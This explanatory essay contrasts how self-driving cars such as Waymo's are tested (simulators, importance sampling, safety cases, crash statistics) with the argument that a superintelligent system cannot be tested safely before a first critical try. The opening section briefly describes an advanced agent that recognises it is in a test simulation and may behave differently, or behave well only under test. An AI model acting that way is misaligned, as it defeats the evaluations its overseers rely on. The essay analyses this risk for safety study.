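# Testing self-driving cars and testing superintelligence: why finding failures in advance works for one and may not for the other

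## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies that build self-driving cars test them in simulators, on closed tracks and on public roads, and fix the faults they find. Many writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, think developers could not do the same with a superintelligent system. When a simulated car brakes for no reason, nobody gets hurt, and an engineer can change the software and repeat the test. If a superintelligent system failed worldwide, there might be nobody left to correct it.

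The contrast between testing self-driving cars and testing superintelligence combines several claims. They concern how varied a system's situations are, how bad its failures can get, how closely tests resemble real use, and whether the system acts differently when it is being tested. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others, so it helps to consider them separately, which requires a few definitions.

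### Definitions

A *narrow system* is an AI system that its developers built for one kind of task in a limited setting, such as driving in certain cities. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) considers a system specific to its domain if nobody can switch it to a different one without redesigning much of it. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, cannot sort mail. "Narrow" describes a system's range, not its skill. Deep Blue played chess far better than its programmers did, and a self-driving taxi would still be narrow if it drove better than any person.

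*Superintelligence* is usually defined as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". A system that outdid the best specialists in physics, law, programming and negotiation would be a good candidate, but a chess program would not, however strong it was. No superintelligence exists yet. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neither narrow nor superintelligent, because they work across far too many subjects to count as narrow and people still outperform them in some.

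A *failure mode* is a distinct way a system can go wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* gives the example of phantom braking, in which a self-driving car brakes hard for no obvious reason and the car behind may run into it. A hundred sudden stops with the same cause count as one failure mode, and a single repair may deal with all of them.

A *simulator* is a program that computes what a car's sensors would register and how the traffic around it would move, so that the driving software can run without a car. An engineer can use it to simulate a child stepping out from behind a parked van ten thousand times, varying the timing by a fraction of a second each time.

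A system has *global reach* if its actions can affect most of the world, directly or by spreading. An AI system that could copy itself onto computers in every country would have global reach, but a taxi service in one city does not. The argument concerns a system that has both global reach and superintelligence, though a system can have either one without the other. A fairly unintelligent computer worm can spread around the world, while a superintelligent system inside a sealed building would affect little outside it for as long as the seal held.

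A *recoverable failure* is one after which people can still notice what happened, stop the system and correct it. If a self-driving taxi freezes in the middle of a junction, somebody tows it away and the company changes the software. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity, where people can recover from or cope with an "endurable" harm but not a "terminal" one. In these terms a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, but it is still a recoverable failure because other people can ground the fleet, investigate and repair the fault.

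Bostrom's scheme also includes global harms that people can recover from, such as the thinning of the ozone layer. He calls a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People who make the argument about testing have outcomes of this kind in mind.

### The argument step by step

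Testing a self-driving car works because:

1. The car meets a limited range of situations.
2. Its failures are local and recoverable.
3. The conditions of the test resemble the conditions of use.
4. The car does not behave differently because someone is testing it.

The argument then continues:

5. A superintelligent system with global reach lacks all four of these properties.
6. Therefore, developers cannot rely on testing and fixing to find its failure modes in time.

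"In time" means before a failure from which nobody can recover.

The argument developed over more than two decades. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that existential risks leave "no opportunity to learn from errors". In his 2014 book, he imagined driverless vehicles getting safer as they get smarter, until a much stronger system turns on its makers. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker ruled out beta testing, in which developers release almost finished software to users who report its faults. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about the "first critical try". Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in *A Closer Look at Before and After* (2025), an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, that developers must align an AI system before it is powerful enough to kill them. Aligning a system means getting it to pursue the aims its developers intend.

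Engineers can think of dangerous situations beforehand when the range of situations is limited. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a nuclear reactor, whose designers imagine particular events, such as a failed valve or an overheating core, and make sure that none of them ends in catastrophe. A toaster is designed with only bread in mind, so putting cloth in it may start a fire. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it is relatively easy to envisage the safety problems of an AI system that works in one domain. They regard a general system, working in contexts that neither its designers nor its users foresaw, as a different class of problem, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker ask what would even count as an edge case for such a system. The contrast with self-driving cars is not a sharp one, though, because the events on a public road can't all be listed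 in advance either. According to IEEE Spectrum, nobody had anticipated phantom braking as a failure mode.

Because a car's failures are local and recoverable, the company and its regulators are still there to deal with a fault that was missed. This does not help anyone find faults in advance. Bostrom lists automobile accidents, along with epidemics and earthquakes, among the dangers that people learned to manage by trial and error. Engineers catch many of a car's faults, but not all, before it reaches the road, and they can repair the rest afterwards.

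Engineers can carry a good result over from testing to use only when the two resemble each other. This resemblance is hard to establish even for cars, as a short proof in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) shows. Suppose that engineers have checked a simulator against reality for one version of the driving software. The probability of an accident is p̂ in the simulator and p on the road, and the two differ by less than 10⁻⁹. The engineers then install a new version, which with probability 10⁻⁸ makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident. If the simulated drivers never get confused by this manoeuvre, the simulator misses an accident risk ten times larger than its supposed margin of error. The original check, though sound for the old software, therefore does not guarantee that the simulator is accurate for the new version.

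For cars, test conditions resemble real driving only approximately, and engineers have to establish the resemblance again as the software changes. Testing a superintelligent system is harder still, because a test that could not kill anyone has to withhold from the system the power that would make it dangerous. Yudkowsky (2026) makes this point in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), where he writes that safe test conditions differ from dangerous ones partly because they are safe.

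A self-driving car behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it, because its software just turns sensor readings into steering and braking. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, described how a more advanced agent could differ. An agent that builds a model of its surroundings might learn from that model that people have set up a simulation to test agents, that it is inside the simulation, and that they will look at the results only when the run is over. Its choices could then depend on this knowledge. None of this requires malice, and Hibbard warns against thinking of the agent as a person.

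The four properties are not equally important to the argument. The conclusion requires only that some failures are impossible to recover from and that the tests have a serious gap. If people could recover from every failure, poor tests would still cause problems, but developers would find the remaining faults in use and repair them. If tests caught everything, no irrecoverable failure would get through. An unlimited range of situations, unrealistic test conditions, or a system that behaves well only under test could each be enough to create the gap. The fifth step is that the superintelligent system has none of the four properties, which is more than the conclusion requires.

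A critic therefore has two ways to defeat the argument. One is to show that people could recover from anything such a system did wrong. The other is to show that tests would catch every final failure beforehand, which requires that the tests cover enough situations, that they are realistic enough, and that the system behaves the same way under test as it does in use. Evidence that a system cannot tell when it is being tested would help with the last requirement, but the conclusion would still hold if the tests covered too few situations.

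### Three different conclusions

People who discuss this argument often run together three conclusions: that tests can teach nothing about a superintelligent system, that they cannot teach enough, and that the system will probably fail. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, separates them with some care, and a little notation makes the separation sharper. Let *p* be the probability that a new system has a failure mode from which nobody could recover. Let *q* be the probability that, if it has one, tests reveal it in time for a repair. The chance that the flaw is still there when people put the system to use is then

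*p* × (1 − *q*).

Anyone who thinks we learn nothing from tests must put *q* at zero, while anyone who thinks we don't learn enough from them need only believe that *q* is too low to rely on. Predicting disaster also requires a view about *p*, because the whole product must be large.

Hardly anyone defends a *q* of zero. Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on this subject, grants in *AGI Ruin* that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems". In his 2026 essay he complains that critics turn his warning into advice to "learn zero things" from earlier AI systems. The critics have a case too. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had earlier accused him of conflating the claim that nobody gets a second chance with the claim that nobody can learn from experiments before the first one, and readers who commented on the essay disagreed about whether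 his older writing justified the charge. One of them compared the dispute to a painter who asks whether she will sell enough pictures to cover the rent and is told that selling pictures brings in money, which doesn't answer her question.

The premises do not support a *q* of zero in any case, because a test under unrealistic conditions can still expose a real fault. But a clean result may mean only that the test did not reach the fault.

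Whether developers can learn *enough* from tests is a question of degree. Carlsmith points out that people do sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by working in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. He sees the core worry as being that AI developers cannot do this, and he thinks that claim needs its own defence. The premises give reasons to believe it, but they do not establish how similar the settings must be or how far short a given set of tests would fall.

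Nothing in the premises supports the prediction that the system will probably fail. Carlsmith's example is a sip from a newly bought bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker would have no chance to learn from the mistake. People still drink bottled water without testing it because *p*, the chance of poison, is tiny, so a low *q* does little harm.

A writer needs further premises to get from weak tests to probable disaster. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker add the principle that every security system eventually fails, a much stronger claim than anything in the six steps above. Yudkowsky adds a long list of further difficulties. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) sets out what a full case would need. It starts from the premise that safeguards may miss dangerous behaviour, particularly when deployment differs from testing. Someone arguing for an existential risk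 must also explain why an AI system would misbehave, how its abilities and permissions would let it do great harm, and how the harm could become permanent despite the remaining chances of survival or restoration.

As stated, the argument supports at most the claim that we cannot learn enough from tests. Suppose, for example, that tests would catch half of all final failure modes. If *p* is one in a thousand, the flaw remains in one system in two thousand; if *p* is 80%, it remains in 40% of systems. The premises are consistent with both cases.

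The weaker claim still matters a good deal, because people who cannot run the test have to act on estimates of the risk. Before the first atomic bomb went off, there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the detonation as the first existential risk that people created, because people can act only on the probabilities that their knowledge supports at the time. Developers who could not test for a final failure would be in a similar position. They might have good reason to think such a failure unlikely but still be unable to bring their estimate below one in two thousand, which is a high risk when everyone would die.

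## How a self-driving car is tested before it carries passengers

A self-driving taxi goes through about seven stages of testing, from a written description of where it will drive to a service across whole cities. The best-documented case is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Its engineers move back and forth between the stages, because they simulate new scenarios when something unexpected happens on the road and must test every fix in the simulator. The order still matters because each stage adds something the earlier ones left out, and mistakes can cause physical damage from the test track onwards.

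### Before the car reaches a public road

Engineers first choose the conditions in which they intend the car to drive, such as the roads, weather, speeds and times of day. These conditions are called the car's *operational design domain*, and much of the design depends on them. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) points out that a car for motorways needs sensors that reach farther ahead than a car for residential streets with a 25 mph limit. Regulators use the domain too. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a new domain on 21 November 2025, Waymo attached the written statement and a map to a filing with the state's utilities commission.

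Engineers find some faults at this point, on paper, by working through how parts could fail and what would happen next. If the power steering or braking fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still steer or brake by pushing harder. A driverless taxi has nobody to do that, so Waymo orders its vehicles with backup steering and braking.

An analysis on paper covers only the situations its writers thought of. Recordings of earlier drives contain some that nobody would have listed, so engineers replay them to new versions of the software and check what the software would have done. Webb and colleagues value this method because it scales easily and individual developers can run it themselves.

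Nobody in a recording can react to what the new software does. If it brakes a second earlier than the old software did, the recorded van behind keeps to its original path and passes through the taxi, so the engineer can't tell whether a real driver would have stopped in time. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares plain replay to stepping into a video in which the traffic doesn't respond to anything the car does.

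*Closed-loop simulation* removes this limit by having the other road users respond. It can catch failures that develop between two drivers, as when a taxi slows to let a lorry merge, the lorry slows as well, and then both set off at once. Engineers can also simulate events they could hardly arrange on a real road, such as a car cutting across three lanes of a motorway. Waymo runs thousands of simulated scenarios in which only immediate braking or steering will prevent a crash, and compares the results with those of a simulated human driver who is unimpaired and looking at the danger. The software has to reach a minimum score in each group of scenarios, so good results with other cars can't make up for bad results with cyclists.

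Waymo has simulated tens of billions of miles, far more than people could watch, so it uses a second AI program, the Critic, to pick out bad driving for its engineers. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving software, the simulator and the Critic were all developed from the same underlying model. Improvements to that model can help all three, but a flaw in it could also affect all three. If the model represented the movements of people on electric scooters poorly, the driving software might misjudge them, the simulator might generate too few difficult encounters with them, and the Critic might miss the software's mistakes. Later stages of testing do not depend on the model, so they offer some protection.

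The next stage is the test track, where engineers can check how a real car behaves when part of its braking system fails. They can also check whether the simulator models the car accurately. Waymo, for example, performs the same hard braking on a track and in simulation, then compares the two. If the simulated brakes were slightly too good, some crashes would appear as near misses, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

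### On public roads

A test track contains only situations that someone staged. When Waymo expands to a new place, its staff first drive there by hand. The software then drives while a trained operator sits ready to take over. This stage exposes the car to strangers with their own habits, and it can reveal risks that nobody knew about. Mistakes also have more serious consequences than on a track. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that physical AI has no "reboot or reload or refresh", and that its makers have to deal with the consequences.

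When an operator takes the wheel during a test drive, nobody knows whether the car would have crashed or braked by itself. Waymo's engineers therefore simulate what the software would have done from the moment of the takeover. Webb and colleagues consider this more credible than simulating the whole drive, since the software really was in control for nearly all of it. But the few simulated seconds matter most, and they depend on a model of how other people would have reacted.

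An operator can also hide problems. If a taxi stops at a blocked junction and the operator steers it round the obstruction, the operator may prevent a traffic jam that the car would have caused on its own. Running cars without an operator in a few areas removes this help. Waymo introduced driverless operation slowly. By September 2020 its cars had driven more than 20 million miles under software control, but only 74,000 of them, less than 0.4%, without a human driver. The company now maintains that no amount of simulation or supervised driving can replace driverless miles. It has a commercial reason to say so, since it has more of them than its competitors, but the reasoning is sound, because a test with an operator on board can't fully show what happens without one.

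Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to run a commercial service. Light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each phase, and heavy ones 500,000. These distances are long enough to expose frequent faults but not rare ones. For example, a fault that causes a crash once every ten million miles has about a 1 in 200 chance of causing one in 50,000 miles.

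Wider release can therefore still uncover failures, and Waymo treats it as a stage of testing too. According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), the company decides how to carry out a release as well as whether to go ahead. It can exclude dense fog from the domain for now, send new software to part of the fleet first, and cap the number of miles the fleet may drive. It can also allot fewer of those miles to a city where the rain is heavier or less predictable. Staff then check whether the cars perform as expected from earlier tests, and can suspend the service if they don't. The paper reports that single events have blocked a whole deployment or led to restrictions on one already under way.

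### The safety case

Someone has to decide whether all this evidence is good enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which proposes the same tool for general AI systems, divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, such as keeping a risk below some threshold; the arguments that the system meets it; the evidence for those arguments; and the scope within which they hold. Test results alone are not a safety case, because they lack the reasoning that connects them to the conclusion. A company whose taxi had passed 5,000 braking tests would still have to explain why those were the right tests.

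Waymo aims for the "absence of unreasonable risk", the usual standard in the car industry. The company judges each release against twelve criteria. One is the predicted number of collisions per million miles, which Waymo breaks down by severity and compares with human driving. Others cover blocked traffic, compliance with road rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and cybersecurity. Several concern the company's own work, such as whether engineers have dealt with every known serious bug.

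The expert in charge of each method reports on how the release performed. A committee of senior managers uses the reports to make a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. Safety specialists who did not develop or run the methods write the safety case, which assesses whether this whole procedure can be trusted. They look for reasons the evidence might not support the conclusion, and another reviewer then checks their work for bias.

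The weak point of the process is its final step, a qualitative judgement made only by Waymo employees, which nobody outside the company can repeat. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets and acknowledge that no one can yet combine the risks from such different sources into a single figure. Outsiders can assess the design of the process, but not how narrowly a given release passed. Critics say that safety cases in general give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review.

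Regulators have adopted the safety case anyway. California's new rules require one, and so does the first international regulation for driverless cars, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as central to that regulation.

### How simulators find rare failures faster than driving does

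Ordinary driving is an inefficient test because crashes are rare. An average American driver has about 1.9 per million miles, so a simulator that faithfully reproduced normal traffic would spend nearly all its time on uneventful journeys. Engineers can speed up testing by making dangerous events common, but then the simulated car crashes far more often than a real one would. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by reducing the weight of each crash according to how much more often its circumstances arise in the simulator than in real traffic.

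Suppose that another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and that the self-driving car crashes in 1% of these cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is one in a million trips. An engineer could measure this rate by simulating 100 million ordinary trips, or could instead put a sharp cut-in into half of all simulated trips. Cut-ins would then be 5,000 times as common as in real traffic (0.5 ÷ 0.0001), so each simulated crash should count as 1/5,000 of a crash.

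| | Ordinary traffic | Cut-ins in half of all trips |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trips | 100,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Trips with a sharp cut-in | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Crashes (expected) | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Weighted crashes ÷ trips | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Both methods give the same answer with the same precision because both are based on about 100 crashes in 10,000 cut-ins. The second needs only one five-thousandth as many trips because it skips almost all of those on which nothing could have gone wrong.

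In general, let *f*(*x*) be the probability of a course of events *x* in real traffic and *g*(*x*) its probability in the simulator. After *n* simulated trips, the estimated crash rate is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) over all trips that ended in a crash.

The method works only if *g*(*x*) is above zero for every course of events that could lead to a crash on real roads. If the software also crashes into mattresses that fall off lorries, but the simulator has no mattresses, the estimate will omit those crashes however long the simulator runs. The engineer also needs to know *f*. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the engineer believes, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and further runs will reduce the estimate's random error without correcting this one.

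Danger in real traffic usually comes from several vehicles at once, and the hard part of testing is choosing which combinations of their moves to make common. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used a neural network to make this choice. The network controlled the cars around the one being tested. Every tenth of a second, each of these cars had 33 options: change lanes left, change lanes right, or choose one of 31 rates of acceleration and braking. Over ten seconds, a single car has more than 10¹⁵⁰ possible sequences of moves, and hardly any of them endanger anyone.

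The network had to learn by trial and error when a surrounding car should do something hostile. Ordinary training failed because irrelevant moments far outnumbered informative ones. Feng's team therefore discarded every moment without danger, which in one experiment was 99.3% of the total, and trained the network on the rest. A network rewarded for causing as many crashes as possible might have found one easy kind and repeated it, so when the aim was to measure the crash rate, the team rewarded the network for making the weighted estimate less noisy.

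In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 tests in the hostile traffic, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million in natural traffic. After the team weighted the crashes, the two rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. The researchers needed about 91,000 hostile tests or 190 million natural ones to reduce the margin of error to 30% of the estimate, so the new method was roughly 2,100 times faster. This gain was smaller than the roughly 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency because the weights were unequal, unlike those in the example above, and a few heavily weighted crashes can change an estimate sharply.

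Feng and colleagues summarise the speed-up as a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. That range is fair, but its two ends come from different kinds of test. In pure simulation, the speed-up ranged from 940 for trips of 25 kilometres to about 2,400 for a busy German roundabout. The much larger figure comes from two test tracks in Michigan, where a real Lincoln drove among virtual cars. The researchers needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, against a calculated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic, which would have been too many to carry out. The speed-up was therefore about 160,000 on the first track and 180,000 on the second.

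Each of these speed-ups was also measured within a model of natural traffic that the team had built from recorded driving. The results show that the team could get the model's estimates sooner, but they can't show that the model was accurate. It covered moving vehicles and the shape of the road but left out weather, among other things.

### The Waymo World Model

Simulators have since become far richer. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates whole scenes, including what the car's cameras and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) would register. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned how the world looks and moves from a very large collection of videos. Most simulators in the industry learn only from a company's own drives. Genie 3's broader training lets the World Model produce scenes that no Waymo car has recorded,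 such as a tornado, an elephant in the road, or a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

Engineers control the model in three ways. They can describe a change in words, such as adding fog or making it dusk. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also change what the taxi does, for example to see whether it could safely have gone first in a recorded drive where it gave way. Older methods that reconstruct a recorded scene tend to break down visually when the taxi leaves its original route, because the cameras never recorded the view from there. The World Model fills in the missing parts. It can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded there.

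Waymo describes the results as highly realistic, but its announcement contains no test or measurement of how closely they match reality. Waymo mainly offers examples to look at and makes the reasonable point that simulations from real footage are the most faithful. Looking real to a person is a weak standard because driving software might respond to faint patterns in the lidar data that no viewer would notice, or ignore errors that a viewer would find obvious.

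Webb and colleagues describe stronger checks that Waymo was already using on its older simulators in 2020, such as comparing simulated braking with real braking on a track and continually comparing simulations with real driving. Similar checks could work for a generated street in the rain, because Waymo has plenty of real ones to compare it with. They are much harder to do for the elephant. The makers of a generative simulator have the least to compare it with in the scenes where it is most useful.

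The World Model also helps engineers find failures, unlike the method of Feng and colleagues, which estimates crash rates. If a simulated taxi drives into floodwater, engineers have found a failure they can repair, however rare such floods are. To estimate a crash rate, they would also need to know how often a taxi meets that kind of flood, and they can't learn that just by generating a convincing video of one.

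### The simulation gap

The *simulation gap* is the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the world. It can arise because the simulator leaves something out, like the mattress, or gets something wrong, like the brakes. It can also appear after a software update, as the proof about confused human drivers showed.

A related problem is called *Doyle's catch*, after the American control engineer John C. Doyle. According to the safety researcher David Woods, modern simulation and prototyping tools make it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything" if the conditions are ideal enough. A team that wants to show its taxi coping with a tornado can choose the tornado, the street and the traffic, and can leave out the mud on the sensors. Even an honest demonstration is little evidence that the taxi can cope with other tornadoes, and preparing it for those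 may take many times more effort than the demonstration did.

The later stages of testing are the main defence against both problems, since track tests check the simulator's results and road tests check the results of both. New international rules also require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). A June 2026 proposal, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an online record of vehicle regulations, would make manufacturers document the scope of each simulator they use and identify its limitations.

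### Why driving suits simulation

Despite these difficulties, driving is close to a best case for simulation. Engineers understand the physics of a moving car very well, and when they are unsure, they can take measurements on a test track. They are less sure about human behaviour. Webb and colleagues acknowledge "a fair degree of uncertainty" about how people would respond to a self-driving car, and still more about pedestrians and cyclists.

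Dangerous situations on the road are also short. The crashes that Feng and colleagues describe in detail each happened within about ten seconds. A simulator therefore has to be accurate only briefly, and small errors have little time to build up. Waymo found that longer scenes in the World Model take more computing and that their quality is harder to keep stable, which suggests how much it helps that dangerous situations are short.

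A car can do little more than steer, speed up, slow down and signal. The vehicles around it have much the same choices, which is why Feng's team could represent a driver with 33 options. The number of possible sequences is still enormous, but they all consist of the same simple moves, so none of them gives the car an ability that its engineers didn't know about.

Finally, people broadly agree on what counts as a failure. Feng and colleagues define a crash as contact with any object, at any speed, that causes death, injury or damage to property. A computer can apply that definition to millions of runs without human judgment. The agreement does not extend much further. Webb and colleagues found no accepted answer to how safe is safe enough. A taxi that blocks a fire station's exit has also failed badly, even though it has not crashed. Waymo sets separate targets for cars that block traffic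 or get stranded, and it has to decide for itself how many such incidents are too many.

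## What millions of safe miles prove

Once a self-driving car carries passengers, its makers can count its failures instead of predicting them. If a certain kind of failure has never happened over a long distance, it might be impossible or just rare enough not to have turned up yet. A short calculation gives an upper limit on how common it could still be.

### The limit that a clean record sets

Let *r* be the number of failures per mile, and suppose that it is constant. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − *r*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is small, this is almost exactly

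exp(−*rn*),

which means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −*rn*. The product *rn* is the number of failures to expect in *n* miles. If a car should fail once in that distance on average, it still has a 37% chance of a clean record. If it should fail three times, the chance falls to 5%.

If self-driving cars had a true failure rate above 3/*n* per mile, they would have less than a 5% chance of driving *n* miles without a failure. Statisticians therefore treat 3/*n* as a 95% upper limit on the rate after *n* miles with no failures. After 3 million miles without an injury, for example, the limit is one injury per million miles. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the clean record can't show that.

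In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy institute, worked out what this means for deaths. They started from the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death before its makers could say, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

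Even a much safer fleet would probably not drive 275 million miles without a death. At half the human death rate, it could expect about 1.5 deaths over that distance and would have only a 22% chance of none. Kalra and Paddock therefore treat 275 million miles as a minimum, and then ask how far a fleet must drive if it has some failures.

To estimate a fleet's death rate to within 20%, a researcher must observe about 96 deaths, because (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have that many deaths in 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, a test must cover about 11 billion miles. If the fleet is only 5% safer, the test must cover 215 billion.

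| Miles needed to | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| show, with no failures, that the rate is no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock also converted these distances into years, using an imaginary fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. That fleet would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. By March 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, nearly ten times as much as the imaginary fleet (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would still take more than 50 years.

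### Waymo's record on injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million *rider-only miles*, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers. The company calculates that this is 55 fewer crashes, a 95% reduction, which implies that its taxis had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

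Luck can't plausibly explain why the taxis had 3 serious crashes instead of the 58 expected from the benchmark. If their true crash rate had matched the benchmark, the chance of 3 or fewer would have been less than 1 in 10²⁰. The comparison could still be misleading if Waymo's method of calculating the benchmark is flawed.

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the areas where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its taxis haven't yet driven enough miles for a comparison. Some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others, so Waymo also weights each part of a city by how much its taxis drive there. This matters because the human rate of serious crashes is about four times as high in the San Francisco benchmark as in the Phoenix one.

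Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. When two human drivers collide, both cars count toward the human crash rate, just as both cars' miles do. Counting that collision only once would make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo includes crashes that were someone else's fault, for both its own cars and human drivers, and classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

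Waymo still can't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are generally more frequent late at night. Its benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk drivers and people in cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo also needs a police report to classify an injury as serious, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get one in time, so the true number of serious crashes could be higher than 3. But these problems would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Three crashes are consistent with a long-run average of up to about 9 over the same distance, so the benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for Waymo's advantage to disappear.

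Waymo does this analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data for others to check, takes its crash counts from reports that the law requires it to file, and uses methods that have passed peer review. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. This supports the direction of Waymo's result, though not its exact figure for serious injuries.

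An average over all crashes also hides how much the improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's taxis had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where 404 were expected, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where 169 were expected. The figures count only crashes, so they leave out a taxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### Why the record proves less about deaths

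Waymo groups fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes in its reports. It says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference between its rate of fatal crashes and that of human drivers.

At the national rate RAND uses, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet that was exactly as deadly would have a 5% chance of no deaths over that distance, a 21% chance of at most one, and a 43% chance of at most two. Even a record of no deaths would therefore be only borderline evidence that the taxis were safer. The calculation is rough because the national rate includes freeways and motorcycles, but the expected number of deaths would still be small with a better benchmark.

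With so few events, it also matters a lot which ones count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) gives the police account of a death in Dallas that August, in which a car knocked a man into a Waymo in the opposite lane. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) gives Waymo's account of a crash in Los Angeles, in which a car struck a pedestrian, swerved across the road and ran into the taxi. Both crashes happened after June, so neither is in the figures above. Under Waymo's rules, a crash can count even when the taxi did nothing wrong, which is fair to human drivers because their benchmark includes blameless drivers too. But one such crash hardly changes a total of 58, while it could double or triple a count of deaths.

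A car that avoids most crashes that cause serious injuries will probably avoid many fatal ones too, because many fatal crashes are more violent versions of the same crashes. A Waymo study provides further indirect evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced a driver who had been responding to someone else. These results depend on the simulator, though, and on the assumption that self-driving cars kill people in the same ways as human drivers do. A fault that was harmless on nearly every trip but deadly on a few could leave the injury figures almost unchanged.

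The RAND study and Waymo's record can both be right, though people sometimes treat them as contradictory. The distance needed to show that a fleet is safer depends on the harm and on the size of the improvement. With no serious crashes at all, a fleet would need only about 14 million miles to show that its rate was below Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. Billions of miles are necessary when the improvement is small and the harm is as rare as death. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, published by the security expert Bruce Schneier in December 2025, sets similar claims side by side. It quotes a neurosurgeon who called driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and compared them to a drug so effective that doctors stop the trial early, and then gives Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone.

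### What the calculation assumes

To apply 3/*n* to future driving, an engineer has to assume that the failure rate, the conditions and the software stay the same, and that one failure does not make another more likely. None of these assumptions is exactly true of a taxi fleet.

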